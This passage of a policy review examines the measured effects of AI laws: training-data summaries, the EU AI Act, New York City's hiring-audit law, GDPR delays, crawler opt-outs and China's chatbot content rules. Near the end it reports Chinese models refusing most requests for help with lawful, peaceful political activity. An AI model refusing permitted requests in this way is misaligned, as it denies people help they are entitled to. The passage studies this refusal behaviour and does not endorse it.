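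Safety researchers are one possible audience. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses its data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments support the first claim for some kinds of biological knowledge. But AB 2013 requires a developer to say only whether and why it cleaned or processed its data, so a developer could truthfully report that it filtered the data for safety without disclosing how well the filter worked.

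Summaries might also help copyright owners decide whom to sue, but plaintiffs have already sued without them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The AI Accountability Lab found in August 2026 that none of the summaries mentioned any of the data sources disputed in current lawsuits over AI training. Regulators may learn more, because they can demand more than the public summary. According to the lab's website, the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary rules.

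A disclosure duty could change the training data before anyone reads the summary. Shen and colleagues suggest that a developer that has to explain where its data came from may avoid generating it with a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms. This change would be hard to detect, because the published summary would not mention the rival's model.

The best-documented response to a training-data summary so far concerns only the summary itself. Blankvoort and colleagues told the four small developers about the faults they had found, and only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote their paper. The team agreed with the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary. Blankvoort and colleagues later gave the summary for Apertus v1.5 a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the original. Neither they nor Shen and colleagues report a case in which a summary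 led a developer to change its data or its model.

### What companies say about complying with the AI Act

Some effects of a law never appear in public documents, but the people who have to comply can describe them. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews about the AI Act in September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people from companies of different sizes, in fields such as banking, healthcare and manufacturing, and from civil society organisations. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, with support from the German AI Association, an industry group.

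Companies generally supported the Act's aims and its focus on risk, but complained of high compliance costs, repetitive documentation and uncertainty about which systems count as high-risk. Smaller firms felt the burden more. The researchers heard these complaints often enough to treat them as themes, but a small, deliberately varied sample can't give a reliable average cost.

The study groups companies' preparations under two headings: learning and building expertise within the company, and fitting the Act into existing processes. Both involve changing company procedures, not redesigning AI systems. The study's themes also include avoiding AI or high-risk products, taking longer to develop products, positioning a business to minimise its exposure to the rules, and "calculated non-compliance".

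Avoiding high-risk products is the response most likely to affect people outside the company. If a firm abandons a program for sorting job applications, employers lose access to it even though what the program does hasn't changed. Applicants may be better or worse off, depending on what replaces it. The public might never learn of the decision, because the firm has no product to document.

These accounts warrant caution. The interviews took place almost a year before the high-risk duties were due to apply, so much of what people said about those duties concerned plans and expectations. The EU has since postponed them. The Commission was also preparing to simplify its digital laws at the time, which gave companies a reason to emphasise costs. A company may be equally keen to describe its preparations as thorough.

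Compliance officers know how many hours the documentation took, and perhaps whether a launch was late, but even honest ones may not know whether a hiring program now rejects fewer qualified applicants, or whether the engineers would have made the same improvement without the Act. Interviews are better for discovering responses that nobody thought to measure, such as a decision not to build a product.

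### Automated compliance

Some of the costs that companies complain about may soon fall. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including running evaluations, writing transparency reports and notifying regulators of incidents. They distinguish administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Automation should reduce administrative costs more directly, and regulation could remain costly even after AI does much of the compliance work.

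O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, jointly propose that legislators pass some rules now that take effect only when AI can do the compliance work below a set cost. This would reduce the risk of burdening companies too early and would particularly help small firms. They also suggest that proper use of AI compliance tools could count as evidence of compliance.

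Documents could be weaker evidence when they are cheap to produce. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with good records can write a detailed summary for $20,000, while one that kept no records would need $500,000 to reconstruct them. A detailed summary is then a fairly good sign that the developer kept track of its data. If a language model can write an equally plausible summary for $50, both developers can publish one, and readers can no longer tell which one kept good records.

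Automation could also make summaries more trustworthy if software produced them directly from the developer's crawling and training records and a regulator could run the same software on the same records. A developer hiding a data set would then have to falsify the records as well as the summary. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best when regulators also automate their oversight. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires developers to publish such records.

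Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason that current summaries are vague. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford to write a detailed summary far more easily than Pleias, a small French developer with some of the highest grades. But the large companies have more to lose from describing their data. Rivals might copy their methods and copyright owners might sue, and cheaper paperwork would not remove either risk.

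## New York City's hiring-audit law

Training-data summaries may lead to so little change because they describe work that developers finished before anyone used the model. New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of that explanation, because it applies when employers use software on real job applicants and requires measurements instead of descriptions.

The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and employers have had to comply since July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or ranks candidates for promotion. Before using one, an employer must have an independent auditor measure how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and must repeat the audit every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection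 (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day for violations.

Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. If an audit shows that a tool favours men heavily, the employer can post the result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. (Meta's settlement with the US government over housing advertisements, by contrast, did set a numerical target.)

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

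The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

US federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is evidence of a discriminatory effect, but it isn't the legal test. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be able to defend it by showing that the tool measures something the job requires, and an employer can still lose in court with a ratio of 0.85.

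Some tools produce a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which may differ from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

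### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the required documents. In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

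Only 18 of the 391 employers posted audit reports, but the data don't show that the other 95% broke the law. Some might not use a hiring tool at all or might have sent their notices by email, while others might have hidden a bad result or never heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation without knowing whether the law covers the employer. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

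Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. For example, an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a software score and 30% each on a CV review and a work sample needs an audit. If a second employer uses the same software but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, it doesn't need one. An applicant to both companies could be scored by the same software and have no way of knowing which one needed an audit.

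Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may have been right. The law's definition could do some good if it leads employers to rely less on software, but outsiders can't check how much weight an employer gives a score.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

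At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In the earlier study, Wright and colleagues counted only nine such ratios out of 386, although they also put the share at 4%, which would be about 15. The two findings can be reconciled because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and one audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would have at least one. Some of the low ratios could therefore be chance results from small groups, and one low ratio in an audit is weak evidence that the tool is generally biased. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men with women overall.

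High ratios may be just as unreliable, because in 83% of the audits the calculations left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, the published ratio for women would be 0.9. The true ratio would depend on the sex of those 50 people and which of them the tool selected.

| The 50 applicants of unknown sex | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
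|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audits | 36 of 100 | 0.90 |
| All women, none selected | 36 of 150 | 0.60 |
| All women, all selected | 86 of 150 | 1.43 |

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information and found 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, since it puts everyone with missing data into one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%.

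Some audits barely tested the employer's own use of the tool. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to share some underlying results. The rules also allow invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these audits, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, and random scores tend to be similar across groups whatever the real tool does.

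### Unpublished audits and abandoned tools

Auditors have seen unpublished results. For *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion to the Cornell study, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors said in these interviews that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

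The law gives employers with poor audit results a reason not to publish them. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 risks a lawsuit, as does a developer that admits to using pirated books, and Local Law 144 offers no protection in exchange. Publishing a ratio of 0.95 is much less risky. The penalty for a single violation lasting a whole year is at most $547,500. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost is about $5,500, and its lawyers could reasonably prefer that risk to a discrimination suit.

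This is good evidence, though not proof, that employers publish audits selectively. The selection can't be complete, because half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contain a low ratio. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have been hiding the result or may have stopped using the tool in New York. It didn't reply when the researchers asked.

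Another employer said that it still uses such tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest sign that the law has had an effect, because it changes which applicants the software judges. But it is one company's account of itself, and it doesn't show that applicants are better off. The people who now read the applications may be more or less biased than the software was, and no law requires an employer to publish impact ratios for its human reviewers.

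Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. That's plausible, but public documents would show little evidence of it. Comparing one year's audit with the next should reveal changes in the tools themselves. Gerchick and colleagues tried this, but found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to reuse data from the same period, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a vendor had changed its product. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish that the law had made any tool less biased.

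Applying a rule at deployment therefore doesn't by itself stop companies from complying only on paper. It does allow a useful measurement, because only a tool in use has a record of whom it selected. But Local Law 144 attaches no consequence to the result and leaves applicants, vendors and other agencies to act on it.

### Enforcement since 2023

For the law's first two years, the city mostly waited for complaints, although few applicants could know they had grounds to complain. The local news site Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025.

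Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its policy as "an education-first approach". Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study that summer.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never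 reached DCWP.

DCWP could have found most of the 17 potential violations, instead of only one, by reading public documents more carefully, without special access or a new legal power. According to the Comptroller, it had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had violated the law. The potential violations concern the audit and disclosure rules, not whether a tool discriminated, so fixing all of them would improve the paperwork but might not change any hiring decisions.

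DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking for demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. These changes make fines more likely, but they don't yet show that employers have changed their practices. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk.

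The audit, publication and notice duties that Cunningham and Witt describe took effect in 2023. The New York City Council's newer measures mostly add study and oversight. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, and a bill from May 2026 would create an AI office with an online complaint portal.

### Rules that attach a consequence to bias

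The law was meant to work by prompting others to act on the audit numbers, and the federal government is now less likely to do so. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact law. Disparate-impact law forbids hiring practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and gives the four-fifths rule its force.

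Amendments to New York State's anti-discrimination rules make an employer liable if its AI tool has a discriminatory effect, unless the employer can show that the tool is job-related and necessary and that no less discriminatory practice would work (JD Supra, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). Since January 2026, Illinois has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. These rules give employers a reason to fix or drop biased tools. But they don't require anyone to publish measurements of a tool's effects, so they don't solve Shavell's problem of victims who never sue.

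Wright and colleagues suggest adding a minimum impact ratio to the audit duty, even though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. They would also extend the law to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give the results, which would remove most of the null compliance problem. Before setting a minimum ratio, though, the city would have to stop auditors from choosing between pooled, historical and invented data. Otherwise, employers could meet the minimum by changing the data set instead of the tool.

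Connecticut addresses the incentive to hide bad results differently. Its law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants but no bias audit. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts hearing a discrimination claim may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. Employers there have some reason to test their tools voluntarily, because the test could help their defence. Courts would have to decide whether it would also help an employer that found a low ratio and kept the tool anyway.

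## Release and crawling records: the effects of privacy law and opt-outs

An employer can respond to New York City's audit law by dropping its hiring software there and keeping it elsewhere. AI developers can similarly withhold a release from Europe while making it available elsewhere. Because they announce releases publicly, researchers can count how often this happens.

A release date shows only who could use a product and when. A company might delay a launch to satisfy a privacy regulator and then release the same model, trained on the same data. Removing data may also barely change a model's answers, as Fan and colleagues found for general knowledge when they left out websites that had opted out of crawling. A delayed release, a smaller training set and a change in the model's behaviour can each occur without the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

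### How often European users have waited

The fullest record of release dates is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, collected 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

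The data set contains 68 delays and non-releases. A release that was late in both places seems to count twice, since 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26) add up to roughly 68. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, which leaves three without a stated cause. Data protection law appears to be the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, as naming the GDPR as the primary cause.

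The researchers read public sources and judged the most likely cause in each case. They call the results tentative, and the study has had no formal peer review. Its main weakness is that the companies wrote much of the public record themselves. A company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame European law, particularly while lobbying for looser rules. But even if GovAI had misjudged a quarter of the 56 cases it attributed mainly to regulation, regulation would still be the main cause in 42 of the 68 cases.

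The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so if the text of the law caused the delays, the UK and EU rates should be similar. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Language could also explain part of it, since an English-only product suits Britain better than Poland.

The longest the EU waited for a model that was top-ranked at the time was 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could build on the same model from the day of the American launch, so companies there could sell products based on it before the public could use Anthropic's own app. The delay probably concerned the app and its users, since Anthropic was already selling the model in Europe. GovAI's findings cover when products arrived and don't include tests of whether their outputs had changed in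 the meantime.

Delays became rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their compliance departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators had clarified the rules. If clearer guidance made the difference, much of the earlier delay came from uncertainty about the law rather than from the duties themselves. The data end before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so they can't show how companies respond to those duties. They also leave out the effects of rules outside Europe, such as the US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw models in 2026.

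Comparing release dates misses some losses. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora, which is not a language model, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK weeks after its launch elsewhere. A start-up may also abandon a product before announcing it. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones.

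### Meta's pause in training on European posts

Meta planned to start training its AI models on the public posts of adult European users in June 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, asked it to wait. Meta paused the plan that month. It also kept its chatbot, Meta AI, out of the EU. Later that year, its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images excluded EU companies and residents, although they could still use products others had built on those models.

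The chatbot that Meta released in the EU in March 2025 could answer questions in text but, unlike the American version, couldn't generate images. Meta also said it hadn't trained the underlying model on data from its EU users. So privacy law, or Meta's caution about it, changed what the product could do, mostly by removing features.

Meta began training on European users' posts on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. The Irish commission said Meta had by then improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use and given people more time to object. Meta had also added filters for the training data and the model's outputs, and steps to remove identifying details. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training.

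The delay is the only effect here that outsiders can measure. Objections and filters must have removed some data, but Meta has not said how many people objected, and its users wrote another eleven months of posts during the pause. The filters may have made the models less likely to repeat personal details. Testing that would require a comparison with a model trained without the filters, and Meta doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

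### Italy's restriction on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked users there. The block restricted access without changing anything the model had already learned about Italians from its training text, and people in other countries could still ask about them.

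On 11 April, the Garante set OpenAI's conditions for suspending the ban, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April. According to the Garante's announcement that day, OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data in training. It had also given people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to that use. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. People could ask OpenAI to erase false information about them, but the company said it was technically unable to correct such information. A few days earlier, OpenAI had given users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training.

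Within a month, one national authority had obtained new rights for people across Europe. The objection form and perhaps the new setting could reduce the data that went into later models. The age check was weaker, since a child could claim to be older. None of these measures required OpenAI to retrain the existing model, so there is little reason to think the order changed ChatGPT's answers between March and May.

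The block also let economists study what happens when people suddenly lose access to a chatbot. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the activity of more than 8,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose, so some people probably still had access.

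A later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with a general fall of 50%, and the larger sample makes them more credible. Neither study shows whether the restriction protected anyone's privacy.

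### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, training its models before identifying a legal basis for using personal data, explaining its practices poorly, and lacking age checks. It also said that OpenAI hadn't run a campaign the authority had ordered in April 2023.

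The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company normally deals with the authority of the country where it has its main EU base on cross-border matters. Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty case and almost nine months before it issued its decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

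The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections and did not rule on the rest, so the judgment leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the ruling a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI.

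The emergency order therefore achieved more than the fine. It took effect at once, and OpenAI made changes within four weeks to regain its Italian users. The fine came 19 months after the order, and OpenAI never had to pay it because the court had suspended it in return for a financial guarantee. The quicker option remains available to national authorities, as the Tribunale di Roma noted that they can still take provisional measures in urgent cases.

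### What the GDPR did to ordinary business data

Causal evidence is better for older uses of data, because the GDPR took effect on a single date, in May 2018, and many comparable firms elsewhere did not have to comply. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. They estimate that the law reduced European firms' data storage by 26% and their computation by 15%.

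These reductions are relative to an estimate of what would have happened without the GDPR. Suppose storage grew from 100 units to 150 at the American firms and from 100 to 111 at the European firms. The European firms would be storing more than before, but 26% less than if they had followed the American trend. The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the GDPR.

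A firm can lose data without its predictions getting much worse. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, examined a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. This is probably because many people who now refused tracking had previously deleted their cookies, which made each of them look like several short-lived visitors. The remaining consumers were worth more to advertisers on average, which partly offset the drop in their number.

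These results may not apply to model training. The firms in both studies collected data from their own visitors and customers, who could often refuse, whereas a crawler copies pages without asking the people mentioned on them. Many firms also lose little by discarding old customer records, while text is the main input for training a language model. The comparison would also be hard to repeat for models, because the same few developers sell on both sides of the Atlantic. If a developer removes personal data from a model that it sells everywhere, American users get the filtered model too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

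### Who opts out of AI training

Unlike privacy complaints, copyright opt-outs let a website owner act without involving a regulator. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked almost 3.45 million reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 for robots.txt rules against AI crawlers and similar signals. About 1.3% had opted out, from 0.70% of the German sites to 3.82% of the Czech ones.

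Website owners often hadn't chosen to opt out themselves. Many small businesses rent their website from a platform that writes the robots.txt file for them, and platform and hosting defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. One template from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, accounted for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet added the opt-out in one update in August or September 2026.

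| Platform | Setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Opts out unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | Opts out unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed file | Owner must switch it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Owner must switch it on | 0.2% |

Owners may object to the use of their work despite the low figures in the last two rows. Patringenaru, writing for the University of California, describes a survey of 203 visual artists in which 96% wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60% were unfamiliar with robots.txt. Opting out can also reduce traffic. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers.

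Lawenda notes that nobody has settled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision. If courts decide it doesn't, a large share of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs could lose their legal force. The study's results also make national copyright law a less likely explanation for the differences between countries. All five countries apply the same directive in their own wording, but the choice of platform accounts for 84% to 90% of the gap between Germany and the two countries with the most Shoptet sites.

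Counting sites understates the effect on training data, because popular sites opt out far more often and contain more text. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens in widely used training collections covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost zero to more than 5%. For the most actively maintained websites, the share was over a quarter. The EU directive dates from 2019, so it can't by itself explain the timing. The spread of chatbots is a more likely trigger, though the directive gave European opt-outs legal force.

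The counts also miss most sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, because Lawenda took the list of sites from that public web archive, which rarely records them. In a random sample from Slovakia's official register of domain names, 4.30% of reachable sites had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

### Whether crawlers obey

A robots.txt file is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) set up websites and recorded which crawlers obeyed the file. Seven did, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and then ignored it. The study also tested 23 crawlers run by third parties, and 20 of them never fetched the file.

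Server logs identify a crawler mainly by the name it gives, so these results are most reliable for companies that identify their crawlers honestly. A company that wanted to ignore an opt-out could make its crawler look like an ordinary browser. An unrelated scraper could also use the name of OpenAI's crawler, and OpenAI would then appear to have ignored an opt-out.

Compliance with robots.txt is worse when a chatbot fetches a page to answer a user's question. Cui, Zha and colleagues found in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* that ChatGPT-User, the OpenAI bot that fetches these pages, opened forbidden pages on the researchers' test server, although OpenAI had said that it followed robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation now includes an exception for ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land. PPC Land also reports that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden addresses. The figure is from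 TollBit, which sells content licensing and so benefits if publishers think that blocking doesn't work.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) used invented facts, rather than crawlers' names, to infer which scrapers supply chatbots. They built 20 websites that showed each visitor different facts. If only one scraper had been shown that Alice came from Los Angeles, and a chatbot later repeated this, the team could infer that this scraper had supplied the page. They tested 18 chatbots and found that some repeated facts shown only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search index had stored a site's content, blocking AI scrapers or even taking the site offline rarely removed that content from the chatbots' answers.

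These fetches happen after training, so they aren't evidence that a developer trained on a forbidden page. They still matter to publishers, because a reader who gets an article's content from a chatbot may never visit the site.

### From an opt-out to the training data

A developer whose crawler always obeys robots.txt may still train on work whose owner has opted out. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file when it copies the site, but keeps what it copied before the owner changed the file. Suppose a magazine with 1,000 articles blocks all AI crawlers in January 2026. Common Crawl already holds 600 of the articles, and other websites have republished 200, including 80 that Common Crawl doesn't hold. A developer could therefore still get 680 of the articles without crawling the magazine's site.

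| What the developer does | Articles available for training |
|---|---|
| Ignores the opt-out | 1,000 |
| Obeys it when crawling, but uses Common Crawl's older copies | 680 |
| Also deletes older copies taken from the magazine's site | 200 |

The developers in the last two rows would look the same in the magazine's server logs. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, took the stricter approach.

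Memorisation tests can't easily distinguish these cases either. Cui and colleagues tested models on text from restricted sites and found that closed models had memorised 382 of 2,622 sentences and open models 93. A memorised sentence shows that the text probably reached the model, but it could have come from a crawler that ignored the restrictions, an old archive or a republished copy. To identify the source, a publisher would need to know which version of Common Crawl the developer used, and most training-data summaries leave that out.

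## Measured outputs of deployed systems under legal duties

Outputs are the part of an AI system that outsiders can measure best. Anyone can put the same question to two chatbots and compare the answers, whereas a publisher can't easily find out which pages a developer trained on. It is harder to tell whether a law caused a difference between two systems. China is a good place to start, because its rules for public chatbots list forbidden outputs and set numerical pass marks.

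### China's content rules and pass marks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before release. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert.

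A national standard in force since November 2025, translated into English in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), sets tests for these duties. Developers must sample each training data source and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to invasion of privacy, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of those risks.

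Two more sets of questions test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by blocking every question about China.

The standard is officially only a recommendation. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, says developers follow it anyway because the authorities also test models before release, in addition to the tests developers run themselves, and provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the data duties are harder to enforce. A company may be able to hide forbidden training data from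 the regulator in a way that it can't hide its chatbot's answers.

### How Chinese and American models handle political requests

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The differences in accuracy were less consistent. Between 6% and 10% of the American models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and about 22% for DeepSeek. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

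The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that general caution or weakness alone does not explain it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government.

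| Developers | Request concerns China | Request concerns a foreign country | Request concerns a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models, share refused | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models, share refused | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the result in the first row, because the requests were otherwise identical. The Chinese models also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%), and this held even for activity that supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts that could lead to collective action but often left criticism alone. The models were less selective than the censors, and refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody.

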